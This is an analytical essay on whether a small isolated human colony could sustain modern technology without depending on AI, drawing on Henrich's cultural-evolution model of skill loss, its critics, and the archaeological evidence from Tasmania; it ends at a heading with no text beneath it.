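# Could a small isolated human group sustain a technological civilization without relying on AI?

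## What would it mean for a small group to keep a technological civilization going on its own?

A technological civilization is a society whose food, health, energy and communications depend on machines and materials that no household could make for itself. Today, making these things is a worldwide effort. A phone or a course of antibiotics requires mines, refineries, chemical plants and machine shops on several continents, run by people who learned the work from those who did it before. Some people hope that a much smaller group, in a space colony or a refuge on Earth, could keep such technology going by itself without relying on artificial intelligence (AI) for most of its work and knowledge.

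The question took its present form in 2010, when the novelist Charles Stross asked on his blog how many people it takes to "maintain (not necessarily to extend) our current level of technological civilization" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*). He put the minimum at 100 million, arguing against easy optimism about space settlement. In a longer extract (reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*), he wrote that a colony could not become autonomous until it covered all the specialities of the civilization that launched it. He noted that even a space suit takes hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, to design and build.

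In August 2010, the political scientist Henry Farrell drew on anthropology in *The Tasmania Effect* to add a problem with learning to Stross's count of jobs. Pupils never learn exactly what their teachers know, so some skill is lost each time one generation trains the next. A large population can make up the loss because it has more of the rare, highly skilled people whom others copy. Farrell took the idea from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two theorists of cultural evolution, who had used models by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich to explain why Tasmanians had such a simple toolkit when Europeans arrived. Farrell said he was no expert and that the argument seemed to rest more on modelling than on evidence.

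His readers disagreed at once. One argued that a literate society can recover any skill from its records and that fewer than a thousand people would be enough, comparing the group to a small university with only engineering and mathematics departments. Another replied that the people who first built a machine had other experts and existing equipment around them. A third mentioned factories with identical plans and machinery that differed greatly in productivity and quality. This points to what researchers call tacit knowledge, which people learn by practicing beside someone skilled and which writing does not fully capture. These blog comments offered no data, but they contain most of the later objections in outline. People who fear a gradual loss of human control to AI now ask the same question about colonies that would stay independent of AI.

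### The argument

Stross's point about jobs and Farrell's about learning can serve as the first two premises of an argument that a small group could not manage without AI:

1. Small isolated populations lose complex skills.
2. A self-sufficient industrial base needs far more people than a small group has.
3. Without trade, only AI and robots can fill the gap.
4. So the group relies heavily on AI or falls to simpler technology.

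The first two premises apply on different timescales. Colonists could arrive with every skill they need and lose some of them over generations, whereas having too few workers would cause problems from the first serious breakdown. Showing that books and schools preserve skills perfectly would rebut premise 1 but not premise 2, since people who know exactly how a chip plant works may still be too few to run one.

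Premise 3 leaves more room for alternatives than its wording suggests. A group short of people might live off stores, choose simpler designs that last longer, have more children, or use the kind of automation that factories had long before AI. Hein, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *World ships*, nevertheless reached a conclusion close to premise 3 by estimating how often parts would need replacing. A world ship is a hypothetical spacecraft that would carry more than 100,000 people between stars for centuries. Drawing on an earlier reliability model, they estimated that the crew would have to replace between one component every 20 seconds and three every second, depending on how reliable the ship has to be. They judged that no crew could find and fix faults that fast, and that the maintenance system would probably need advanced AI. A colony of a few thousand would have far fewer parts, so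 these rates do not apply to it, but it might still need more repairs than its people could handle.

The consequences of losing advanced technology depend on where the group lives. People in a refuge on Earth who lost their factories could go back to ploughs and hand looms and live as most of humanity did until recently. On Mars or in orbit, breathable air depends on machinery, so losing too much technology would kill everyone.

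### Small, isolated and self-sufficient

"Small" can mean hundreds of people, thousands, or as many as a million, and the argument is stronger at some sizes than at others. For example, one of Farrell's commenters pointed out that most modern countries have between two and four doctors for every 1,000 people. At that rate, a group of 500 has one or two doctors, who must treat everything, and a town of 5,000 has ten to twenty. A million people have 2,000 to 4,000, enough for many specialists, although another commenter estimated, without giving a source, that it takes about two million people to support a modern medical school.

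An isolated population receives no goods, migrants or teaching from outside. Few real communities meet that standard, and most proposed colonies would not meet it for a long time. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, the physicist Slava Turyshev (2026) argues that any test of a settlement's independence must count essential expertise on Earth as outside support, along with software checks, reference standards for calibrating instruments, and hidden stores of consumables. A Mars base that grows its own food but calls engineers in California when a pump fails is therefore only partially isolated, and its survival would be little evidence of what its residents could do alone.

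A self-sufficient industrial base has the people, machines and materials to replace everything the society depends on, including the machines themselves, without imports. Turyshev calculates that, under one set of assumptions, a settlement of 1,000 residents growing by 1% a year would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident every year to replace what wears out and to expand.

Stores can hide the lack of such a base for a long time. If S is the usable stock of some material, S_min the least the settlement can safely hold, and D the net amount it loses each year, then the stock lasts (S − S_min) / D years without imports. In Turyshev's example, a thousand residents recycle 4 tonnes of water a day. At 98% recovery, which the International Space Station has reached for the water it collects, they lose 29.2 tonnes a year. With no local source, a usable reserve of 200 tonnes lasts them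 just under seven years. At 99.9% recovery, it lasts 137 years. Several generations could grow up believing that their water supply was sustainable while the reserve slowly ran down. Turyshev would report how many years such a settlement can last rather than call it "self-sustaining".

Making nearly everything locally doesn't help much either. A factory that produces 99% of its needs by weight can still depend completely on the last 1%, because that includes the electronics, seals, catalysts and drug ingredients. Goods that a settlement cannot make and cannot do without are essential imports. One example is the portable blood analyser on the space station. According to a NASA report that Turyshev cites, it needs refrigerated cartridges with a six-month shelf life, regular software updates and an access code. Without resupply, a colony with a working analyser and a full stock of cartridges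 could have no valid blood tests within a year.

### Which technology, and whether it has to advance

Stross asked about current technology, but a group that couldn't keep all of it might still keep much of it. Three levels are useful for judging how much the group would lose.

- **Pre-industrial craft.** People make tools, cloth, buildings, boats and some metal goods from local materials, with power from muscle, wind, water and wood.
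- **Industry of about 1900.** Factories turn out steel, steam engines, machine tools, railways, telegraphs, basic chemicals and some electrical equipment. Doctors have anaesthetics and a few vaccines, but no antibiotics.
- **Current industry.** Semiconductors control most other machinery, and medicine depends on drugs and instruments that need very pure materials and precise manufacture.

Stross observed that the crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could maintain it in every significant way with the tools and expertise they carried on board, while nobody can do that with an airliner. A real group would probably mix technological levels. Surgeons with the equipment of 1900 would still know about antibiotics and blood groups and could use some of that knowledge, so health and understanding need not fall as far as manufacturing.

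The economist John Quiggin made a similar division when he returned to Stross's question in the debate on falling birth rates. *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (John Q, 2025) separately lists the manufactures typical of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, information technology, and a steady flow of innovation.

Innovation should be considered separately, because maintaining a technology is easier than advancing it. In a 2010 comment on Farrell's post, Quiggin objected that people who reproduce things from manuals get, at best, a static set of technologies. Another commenter replied that Stross had asked only for a static set. That seems right, and a group that kept today's technology for centuries without improving it would count as a success. But maintenance also requires some invention, because a colony's ores, water and power supply will differ from those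 its manuals assume, and its engineers will have to work around the differences.

Marginal Revolution treated Stross's question as one about income and guessed that people in a world of one billion, mostly from the wealthier countries, would be about 15% poorer than they are now. A group could become much poorer than that and still know how to make everything, if each item took more of its members' time. It would lose a technology to poverty only if its members could no longer spare the labour for it.

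### How much use of AI counts as relying on it

A colony could rely on AI to different degrees. At the lightest, AI explains procedures and trains apprentices, while people do the work. Few people who want a colony to be independent of AI would object to a searchable library that answers questions. If the AI failed, the colonists would fall back on books and on one another. At the next degree, AI does work such as running a furnace or designing spare parts, but enough trained people exist to take over. A colony relies heavily on AI if essential production would stop when the AI systems did, because no people could take over in time.

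Turyshev sets a condition for recovering from any breakdown in time: detecting the fault, isolating it and restoring service must together take less time than the reserves last. He wrote it for equipment, but it applies just as well to a handover from machines to people. The time available varies enormously. In a sealed habitat of 100,000 cubic metres with 1,000 residents and no working air treatment, carbon dioxide would rise from 0.04 to 0.40 kilopascals, an illustrative control band, in about 16 hours. People could therefore replace an AI system that runs the air plant only if some of them were already trained and close at hand. For systems that plan the renewal of heavy machinery, the margin might be years, long enough for a determined group to retrain.

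Under this definition, premise 2, if true, leads almost directly to heavy reliance. A settlement that uses AI because it has too few people to do the work also has too few people to take over that work. Premise 1 leads to heavy reliance only if people cannot or will not relearn the skills they have lost. If the group has enough people, an AI teacher could restore those skills, and the group would then need the AI less.

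The AI systems are also part of the industrial base. They run on chips, power supplies and cooling equipment that wear out, so a group that cannot replace these will gradually lose its AI, much as it uses up the water reserve.

### Genetic health is a separate question

Discussions of colonies often quote minimum populations that come from studies of inbreeding on starships. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the Minimal Crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage with strict rules on who could have children and arrived at 98 people, which they called a lower limit because their model left out mutation, selection and genetic drift. Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, recommended 40,000 for a five-generation voyage with at least one severe catastrophe. Hein and colleagues reviewed these and other estimates and settled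 on a range of 1,000 to 10,000.

None of these figures measures how many people a society needs to do its work. Turyshev calculates that keeping one person on duty around the clock at a critical post takes about 4.9 people, each working 1,800 effective hours a year. Ninety-eight people could fill about 20 such posts only if all of them worked, including infants, and nobody would be left to farm, teach or make anything. The genetic estimates also don't cover how many people it takes to preserve skills. In their list of preconditions for a world ship, Hein and colleagues gave a population range for genetics but entered "Unknown" for the transmission of knowledge.

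## Why might a small group lose complex skills?

Farrell's argument relies on a mathematical model from Henrich (2004), *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, which shows what determines how many people are needed to preserve a skill. Henrich built the model with Tasmania in mind, but the mathematics is not specific to that island or to stone-age crafts.

### Copying the best

The model follows one skill, such as making fishing nets, through a population of N learners. Each person has a skill level, z, which might measure how straight an arrow shaft comes out or how many separate techniques someone has mastered. Three things happen in every generation:

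1. All the learners find the most skilled person of the previous generation and try to copy that person.
2. Most of them fall short. The most common result is a level α below the teacher's, and this shortfall is the transmission loss.
3. Their results vary, because learners guess, experiment and make different mistakes. The spread is β, and a few lucky or gifted learners end up better than their teacher.

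Henrich drew the learners' results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail that statisticians use for extremes such as record floods. Its average lies 0.577β above its most common value, and the best of N people stands, on average, a further β ln N above that (ln is the natural logarithm). So if the average skill in one generation is z, the best person is at about z + β ln N. A learner who copies that person reaches, on average, z + β ln N − α + 0.577β. Subtracting the old average leaves the change from one generation to the next:

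Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The loss in copying pulls skill down, and the number of learners pushes it up. The two effects cancel at the critical population size:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Average skill falls every generation if the number of learners is below a threshold, N*, and rises if it is above. At exactly N*, the best learner in each generation is on average as good as the best in the last. N* depends only on the ratio α/β, where α is how hard the skill is to copy and β is how much learners vary. Each increase of 1 in this ratio multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7.

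| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed (N*) | Change per generation with 5,000 learners (in units of β) | Change per generation with 1,000 learners (in units of β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 620 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| 10 | about 12,400 | −0.9 | −2.5 |

A group that shrinks from 5,000 learners to 1,000 therefore keeps improving at the easiest of these skills but starts to lose two that it could sustain before, even though nobody has become less intelligent. Henrich's own example starts with 4,000 learners, which by his equation is slightly too few to sustain a skill of difficulty 9, but the contrast he drew holds if the group starts with 5,000.

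Variation among learners helps a group keep complex skills because the next generation copies only the best result, so failed attempts waste only the time spent on them. At difficulty 7, about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the teacher, and at difficulty 9, about one in 8,100. A small group may wait generations for such a person, and until then each cohort copies someone slightly less skilled than the person the previous cohort copied.

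Henrich gave the example of bone-tipped arrows made in Tierra del Fuego to illustrate a hard skill. Making them took fourteen steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, and small errors ruined the result. He contrasted this with diving for shellfish, which takes strength and practice but probably benefits less from watching an expert. In the model, a gifted person may reinvent a hard skill that has been lost, but if there are too few learners, their successors will lose it again.

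### What the model leaves open

The equation gives the direction of change but not where it ends. Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* reproduces the model as a computer simulation. In it, average skill rose in a straight line with 100 learners and a difficulty of 2, and fell in a straight line with a single learner. Neither line would ever level off, which Mesoudi notes is unrealistic, since nobody can have less than no skill. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, in the online simulation library CoMSES, describes a separate model in which complex skills are harder to learn and progress stops at an upper limit.

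Henrich supposed that people whose skill had declined would switch to simpler tools. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, point out that his equation does not include this switch. It describes how well people perform a skill of fixed difficulty, whereas the prediction about Tasmania concerns which skills they keep. If a skill became simpler as it declined, it would also become easier to copy, and the decline might stop at a cruder version that still worked. A colony could, for example, keep making electric motors, but heavier and less efficient ones.

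Andersson and Read also note that a fall in population causes a loss of skills only if some skills were already near the limit of what the population could sustain. If 20,000 people use only skills that 20 learners could maintain, they lose none when their number falls to 5,000. Andersson and Read think hunter-gatherers were in this position, because each band of a few dozen people had to have every skill it relied on. They allow that societies with specialized crafts may be different, and an industrial society has many skills that most of its members never learn.

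The model does not give values of α or β for any real skill. Bell (2015), in *Linking Observed Learning Patterns to the Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, estimated learning parameters for women weavers in the South Pacific, so measurement is possible. Until someone estimates them for precision machining or drug synthesis, the model can't be used to calculate how many people a colony needs. An error of two units in the difficulty changes the answer more than sevenfold, so guessing is too unreliable. Read had earlier objected that Henrich plotted only difficulties above 4 and so made the necessary populations look far too large. At a difficulty of 4, the threshold is about 31 learners.

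The logarithmic relationship also limits a small group's disadvantage. A thousand learners can sustain a difficulty of about 7.5 and a million can sustain about 14.4, so a thousandfold increase in learners doesn't quite double the difficulty they can manage. A small colony would keep most of the easier skills but have trouble keeping the hardest ones, and an industrial base may not work without some of those.

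### Do people really learn from the best?

Henrich assumed that everyone in a society learns a skill from the same master. He knew that no society works this way, but reasoned that if skill declines even when everyone has the best possible teacher, it will also decline when teachers are worse.

Krist Vaesen, who works on innovation at Eindhoven University of Technology, accepted that reasoning in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) but replaced the Gumbel distribution with the more familiar normal one. He found that Henrich's result survived in a weaker form, in which a population had to shrink further to lose the same amount of skill. The normal curve has a thinner upper tail, so extra people add less to the skill level of the best person. By the same logic, a very hard skill would need even more learners than Henrich's equation gives.

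Four years later, he was much more critical. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argued that Henrich's result depends on learners seeking out the most skilled people. When they simulated learners who copied a parent of the same sex, or who copied whatever most people did, population size had no effect on skill. When learners copied at random, population size affected skill only within a certain range of sizes. They also cited fieldwork suggesting that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents.

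Henrich had considered parents in his original paper. Suppose that learners copy the most skilled person a share p of the time and their parents the rest of the time. His equation becomes:

Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

A smaller p slows the change but doesn't move the threshold N*, because the expression in brackets stays the same. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply to the critics by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, said that the simulations of parental and random copying covered only the special case p = 0. When p = 0, the equation gives no change in skill at any population size, as Henrich's paper already implied.

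This reply is correct as algebra, but the equation holds only if children copy their parents with no average loss. Elsewhere in the same paper, Henrich reasons that a learner with only one person to copy will typically choose someone of average skill and end up worse than average. If learning from parents is as imperfect as any other learning, every learner suffers the loss but only a share p gains from having the best teacher. The equation is then:

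Δz = −α + β(0.577 + p ln N)

The threshold rises to N* raised to the power 1/p, so it can depend heavily on the share p. For a skill of difficulty 7, with half of all learning from parents, the threshold rises from about 620 learners to about 380,000. The second figure is rough because the calculation holds the spread of skill in the population constant, and that spread might widen if families taught only their own children.

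Vaesen and colleagues are therefore right that this mechanism does not depend on population size when p is zero. A group of any size then keeps its skills if children copy their parents without loss, and declines otherwise. Neither outcome fits the history of large societies, which have improved many difficult skills over centuries. Something must favour better methods, and the choice of skilled teachers is an obvious candidate.

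The fieldwork also suggests that p is above zero. Henrich and colleagues argue that people usually learn first from their parents and later learn from someone more skilled if they meet one. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they had learned most skills from their parents, yet boys and young men learned hunting from great elephant hunters and healing from respected shamans. The Aka had also recently adopted the crossbow, which could not have spread from parent to child. In Fiji, people were more likely to learn difficult skills from someone other than their parents. Vaesen and colleagues accept the Fijian evidence but deny that it applies everywhere, citing studies in which people learned from kin, followed the majority or experimented for themselves.

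The size of p depends on whether better practitioners teach more learners than worse ones do. In an industrial colony, hardly anyone would learn metallurgy from a parent, but a trainee who goes to whichever instructor is free is copying at random, which Henrich and colleagues treat as equivalent to copying parents. A colony could raise p deliberately, for instance by having its best welder train every apprentice.

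Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) used a variant of Henrich's model that is closer to how people seem to learn. Each child first copies a parent, with the same kind of error as in Henrich's model. The child may then choose a second teacher from among the adults who are more skilled than the child is at that point, and is more likely to choose the most skilled of them. The child keeps the new version only if it is an improvement. Larger populations still reached higher levels of skill.

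Powell and his co-authors used the model to explain why more complex tools and art appeared at different times in different regions during the late Stone Age. The model assumes that people prefer skilled teachers, and Vaesen found that the effect of population disappeared when children instead chose their second teacher at random or followed the majority. He thought this a serious fault because the model was meant to explain a gain in skill, which the assumption makes easier to produce. But the assumption also makes losses harder to produce, so his objection has less force against a prediction that a colony would lose skills.

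### Practice, and the meaning of "complex"

People who notice their skills slipping can also practice more. Vaesen and colleagues cite decades of research showing that performance depends heavily on practice, and they object that Henrich treats a learner's level as fixed. In Henrich's model, more practice would reduce α, the difficulty of a skill. Cutting α from 9 to 7 lowers the number of learners needed from about 4,550 to 620, so better teaching could help a colony as much as a sevenfold increase in learners. But practice and teaching take time, which a group already short of workers may not have.

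They add that people need not abandon a technology after a modest loss of skill. People who once caught 100 fish a day with nets and now catch 90 might accept the smaller catch, store more food or rely more on something else. Henrich and colleagues reply that many tools stop working altogether when people lose one piece of knowledge. People who forget how to make bowstrings, for example, can't use the rest of what they know about archery. Both patterns would occur in a colony, where residents could live with bread that was 10% worse but perhaps not with an airlock seal that was 10% worse.

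Much of the argument comes from different definitions of "complexity". For Henrich, a complex skill is one that is hard to copy. Vaesen and colleagues point out that others define complexity by how many parts a tool has or how much those parts depend on one another, and that the definition affects the result. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) modelled technologies with interdependent parts and found that population size mattered much less. Henrich and colleagues answer that Querbes's model reproduces the population effect when learners copy the best, and that in its other version the copying errors are often so large that learners produce almost random designs.

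Even Henrich's own measure is ambiguous. Vaesen describes two skills with the same α/β ratio, and so the same threshold. The average learner falls short by 3.8 units in one and by 0.042 in the other, so most people would call the second much easier.

Difficulty of learning is the right thing to consider when asking whether a colony would lose skills, whatever it is called. The definition of complexity becomes a problem when researchers test the theory by counting tool parts. Andersson and Read mention stone beads from Khambhat in India, plain spheres with a single part that require an exceptionally difficult technique to make. A count of parts would put them among the simplest objects a society makes.

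### Losing a skill by chance

A skill can also disappear without any gradual decline in quality, when the few people who have it die or nobody happens to copy them. In Henrich's example, eight of ten adults make barbed spears and two make simple ones. In the next generation of twenty, sixteen should make barbed spears, but by chance only eight might. A few more accidents like that would end the craft, even if barbed spears were better.

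The risk of losing a skill depends on how many people have it. Suppose each holder has a one-in-five chance of dying or retiring within a generation without a trained successor. A skill with ten holders would have about a one-in-ten-million chance of disappearing in that time, while a skill with two holders would have a 1-in-25 chance. A colony that relied on fifty skills with two holders each would have an 87% chance of losing at least one of them. This calculation assumes that the holders' fates are independent, but a single workshop accident could kill both holders of a skill.

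Henrich doubted that chance could explain the losses in Tasmania. He argued that chance should remove simple skills as readily as complex ones, and that over thousands of years people should have reinvented something as useful as warm clothing. The argument about reinvention is weaker for a colony, which might need a lost skill within months and lack the equipment to rediscover it.

Small groups can also lose skills by chance. The main objection to Henrich's model doesn't apply to these losses, because they don't depend on learners choosing the best teacher. Henrich and colleagues cite a 2011 model by Lehmann, Aoki and Feldman in which larger populations kept more skills even when people learned only from their parents or at random.

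In *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process, and the number of cultural traits* (2025), Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues modeled a population of fixed size in which people die at random and newborns who know nothing replace them. Everyone invents things at a steady rate, and occasionally a person learns everything that someone else, chosen at random, knows. If such learning is rarer than death, few inventions last. If it is only 10% more frequent than death, a skill that has spread widely enough to escape early extinction ends up known by about 9% of a large population. In a group of 100, that share would be nine people, few enough that the skill could eventually die out by chance.

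When learning was more frequent than death, the simulated population's knowledge grew steadily for long periods, then unpredictably collapsed to almost nothing. People in this model pass on their knowledge as a whole, so a run of deaths can eliminate most of it at once. Wakano and colleagues made this assumption for mathematical convenience and call it unrealistic, and real losses would probably be more piecemeal. Still, several generations of growing knowledge would not by themselves show that a colony was safe.

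### Who counts as a learner

Both mechanisms depend on a skill's effective cultural population, the number of people who learn it from one another, which is seldom the same as the number of residents. Henrich started with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He excluded children and halved the number of adults because men and women did different work, which left about 1,000 learners for a typical skill. Excluding older people, who were unlikely to take up new practices, reduced this to 800, a fifth of the population. By his equation, 800 learners can sustain a skill with a difficulty of about 7.3.

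A simulation by L. S. Premo, described in CoMSES's *Effective population size and cultural evolution*, shows that a group's skill in Henrich's model depends on how many learners try to copy the most skilled person. This holds even though fewer teachers contribute to the next generation when people learn from the most skilled more often. A colony with one superb engineer and ten apprentices has ten learners (N = 10) for that engineer's skills, which can sustain a difficulty of only about 2.9 in the model. Dividing people among specialist groups reduces N further for each skill.

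Regular contact with outsiders helps a small group keep complex skills. Its members can learn from people more skilled than anyone in their own group, and they can relearn skills the group has lost. Powell, Shennan and Thomas found that more migration between groups raised skill in the same way as a larger single population did.

Later models that include such networks differ on how much total population matters. Andersson and Read report that Kobayashi and Aoki (2012) let generations overlap and found that much smaller populations were enough to maintain complex skills. Henrich and colleagues cite a different result from the same work, that population size has a stronger effect than in the original model when populations are large. Baldini (2013) found that the size of people's networks and the rate of copying errors usually mattered more than total population. In a model by Andersson and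 Törnberg (2016), population size was important below about 15 people and made little difference above that, while copying accuracy mattered at every size. These differences show how much the results depend on assumptions about who learns from whom.

In *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*, Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023) modelled how very rare contact between populations affects the number of tools each one keeps. They assumed that people invent tools at a fixed rate, that useful tools are more likely to catch on, and that larger populations are less likely to lose the tools they have. With the rates they chose, the number of tools in an isolated population of N people settles at 0.001 × N², which gives 40 tools for 200 people and 160 for 400. When they linked these two populations so that someone crossed between them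 only once in several hundred time steps, the smaller one rose from 40 tools to about 135. By the same formula, an isolated population would need about 370 people to keep that many.

At any given time, the smaller group had about 55 tools found nowhere else, including some it had got from the larger group, which had later lost them. With very frequent contact, two groups could keep more tools than a single population of their combined size, because each restored what the other lost. Ben-Oren and colleagues call this "cultural rescue". It requires the two groups to lose tools independently, which is plausible for settlements far apart but less so for two that share a climate or a power supply.

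The model's rates were chosen to produce reasonable numbers of tools, not to match any real society, and each migrant in the main simulations brings everything their home group knows. The result still shows why a partially isolated settlement can be a poor guide to a fully isolated one. If contact stopped, the group of 200 would drift back towards 40 tools. At the model's rates, it would take about 1,400 time steps to lose half the tools it had gained through contact, so for a long time its toolkit would still look like that of a much larger population.

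## Did Tasmania and other isolated places lose skills?

Henrich built his model to explain Tasmania, where a small population was isolated for some ten thousand years. People first reached the region on foot during the last ice age. Charcoal and pollen from islands in Bass Strait suggest that they were managing the land with fire 41,600 years ago, according to Cosmos' *Fire data shifts human arrival in Tasmania back 2,000 years*. Rising seas later flooded the land bridge to Australia. Henrich dates this to between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, but *The archaeology of eastern Lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Cosgrove, Webb and colleagues, 2024) puts the separation at about 14,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, 200 kilometres of water separated the islanders from the mainland. Henrich used an estimate of about 4,000 islanders, although other estimates go as high as 10,000.

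The Tasmanians' recorded toolkit had about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Across Bass Strait, Aboriginal Australians had almost all the same tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets, sewn bark canoes and axes with ground edges. The anthropologist Wendell Oswalt counted the types and working parts of the food-getting tools of 23 foraging peoples, and the Tasmanians tied for last.

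### Lost, or never there

A short list of tools does not show that a group lost any. Henrich writes that the Tasmanians had "lost, or never developed" the missing items, and he finds either possibility equally puzzling. The difference matters a great deal for a colony, because colonists would arrive with their skills. Only real losses support the claim that a small group cannot keep what it has. A failure to invent boomerangs would show slow innovation, which is a lesser problem for people who want only to maintain what they brought.

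The evidence for loss varies from item to item:

| Item | Evidence that Tasmanians once had it | What Europeans recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Bone tools | Excavated tools, some at least 18,000 years old | None |
| Fish as food | Fish bones in old deposits, though some researchers doubt that people caught the fish | People refused fish when offered it |
| Fish traps | Indirect: the mix of species in those deposits | None |
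| Warm sewn clothing | Indirect: wear on bone tools that suggests work on hides | Single wallaby skins, with grease and ochre on the body |
| Boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets, barbed spears, tools with handles | Only that mainland Australians had them | None |

Bone tools are the clearest case. The archaeologist Rhys Jones excavated the caves at Rocky Cape, in north-west Tasmania, in the 1960s. Among the tools from 7,000 years ago, about one in four was bone. By 4,000 years ago it was one in sixteen, and from about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Henrich reports that the number, variety and quality of bone tools all fell over this period. The archaeological record is nearly continuous only from 8,000 years ago, so the decline may have begun earlier than it appears.

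Meanwhile the islanders' stone tools became smaller and finer, an improvement, and people brought the stone from farther away. This fits Henrich's model, in which a population can keep improving its easier skills while it loses the harder ones. It also rules out any explanation in which the islanders became worse at everything.

Fishing is the most famous of the skills that Tasmanians supposedly lost. By Jones's figures, fish supplied about 21% of the islanders' meat between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, second only to seals and three times as much as wallabies. Fish bones then become scarcer, and by 3,800 years ago they disappear from sites across the island. European visitors described Tasmanians who were astonished by large catches of fish and disgusted by the idea of eating them. Henrich thinks the disgust came after they stopped fishing, since people who have never seen anyone eat a cold,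 slimy animal tend to find it revolting. That would not explain why their ancestors stopped catching fish.

### Was it a loss of skill?

Vaesen and colleagues argue that bone points are the only artefact archaeologists know the Tasmanians gave up, and that they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. Long after they stopped making bone points, the Tasmanians were still weaving baskets, building bark canoes and waterproof shelters, mining and processing ochre, and making necklaces from pierced shells. Vaesen and colleagues judge all of these harder than making a bone point, along with many of the songs, dances and creation stories that colonists recorded, some as late as the 1830s. A shortage of learners should have ended the hardest skills first, but on this evidence the Tasmanians lost one of the easiest.

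This is a serious problem for the model as an account of Tasmania. One possible answer comes from Henrich's original paper, where he suggests that the islanders' loss of bone tools was linked to their loss of warm clothing. People who no longer sewed hides would have little use for an awl, so a simple tool could disappear because a difficult craft had ended. But the evidence that Tasmanians once sewed warm clothing comes largely from the same bone tools, and the islanders might have stopped sewing for reasons unrelated to skill.

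The two sides also disagree about the crafts that survived. Vaesen and his co-authors count the bark canoes as seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude canoe-rafts that women often had to pull along while swimming in cold water. Neither side has measured how hard any of these crafts is to learn, so both rank them by judgment.

In their 2016 reply to Vaesen, Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depended on it. That may be true, since they also support the theory with experiments and other field data. But their reply did not answer the objection about bone points, and Tasmania is the theory's best-known example.

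Other researchers have proposed that the islanders gave up some practices because they were better off without them. Harry Allen argued in 1979 that giving up fish made sense where people could eat fatty seals and mutton birds. Ron Vanderwal suggested that grease and ochre protected the skin better than clothing did as the climate cooled. Henrich replies that people could have kept fishing as a fallback for bad seasons, and that the bone tools suggest Tasmanians wore sewn clothing during the last ice age, when it was colder. He also objects that these explanations each address a single loss, usually fishing, and don't account for the other missing tools.

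Fish may never have been as important as Jones thought. Bassett proposed in 2002 that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered there, since the sizes and species of the fish match a seal's diet. Henrich questions this because seal bones continue through the later layers while fish bones do not. In *Did the Tasmanian Aborigines eat fish?*, Cosgrove (2016) used material that Jones had excavated at another cave, Sisters Creek, and concluded that fish were perhaps only a minor food at many sites and that people gave them up gradually. A gradual decline seems to fit the loss of a skill better than it fits a sudden taboo. But people lose little by giving up a minor food, so the decline needs no special explanation.

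The dates complicate every explanation of the loss. Disspain, Manne and Lambrides point out in *There were plenty of fish in the sea* that most of the coastline early Australians used is now under water, so it is hard to know how much they fished. If Jones was right about the bones, Tasmanians kept fishing for at least 6,000 years after the sea cut them off. Isolation might still have eventually caused the loss, but something else must explain the timing.

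### Tierra del Fuego and the Tiwi islands

Henrich answers the ecological explanations mainly by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, about ten degrees farther south. If a cold, wet coast made nets, bone tools and warm clothing not worth having, people on similar coasts should have given them up too. Like the Tasmanians, the Ona and the Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego moved about in small bands and lived on seals, birds, shellfish and land animals.

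Their equipment was far more elaborate than the Tasmanians'. They hunted with bows, slings, bird snares, seal nets and four kinds of barbed spear, including a harpoon with a detachable head and a line. They ate a good deal of fish. They sewed capes, leggings and moccasins from skins, and greased their robes as well as their bodies. The Yahgan travelled in sewn bark canoes with proper paddles. This makes it very hard to blame climate for the whole Tasmanian pattern, though there may still have been a local reason for giving up one item, such as fish.

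The Fuegian comparison is weaker evidence for the effect of population size. Henrich puts the Fuegian population at at least twice that of Tasmania. In his equation, doubling the number of learners raises the difficulty of the skills a population can sustain by only 0.7, or about a tenth of the Tasmanian level. That is a very small increase to account for bows, harpoons and sewn canoes. If the model is right, most of the difference must come from contact, for which Henrich has good evidence. Fuegian baskets, cradles and clothing closely resembled those of peoples along the Chilean coast. The Fuegians were only partially isolated, and they too lacked things other foragers had, including fishhooks, drills, axes and pottery.

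The Tiwi, who tied with the Tasmanians for last place in Oswalt's comparison, seem to fit the theory better. About 5,500 of them lived on two islands 50 kilometres off northern Australia when Europeans arrived, and they had had little contact with the mainland, which they apparently believed was the land of the dead. But their islands are tropical, and tropical foragers in Oswalt's sample had simpler tools on average than temperate ones, so climate may explain some of the simplicity that Henrich attributes to isolation.

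Henrich also cites the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, to show that cool weather does not make people give up fish. They depended on fishing in a climate much like Tasmania's. But the Moriori were also a small population on remote islands, and they kept the skill for centuries. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, a philosophical assessment of models like Henrich's, notes that critics have found other small populations with highly complex technology. With so few cases, the conclusion depends heavily on which ones a writer picks. Comparisons of many societies, such as a study of ten groups in Oceania, are a better test of whether population size matters.

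### How the idea of decline served colonists

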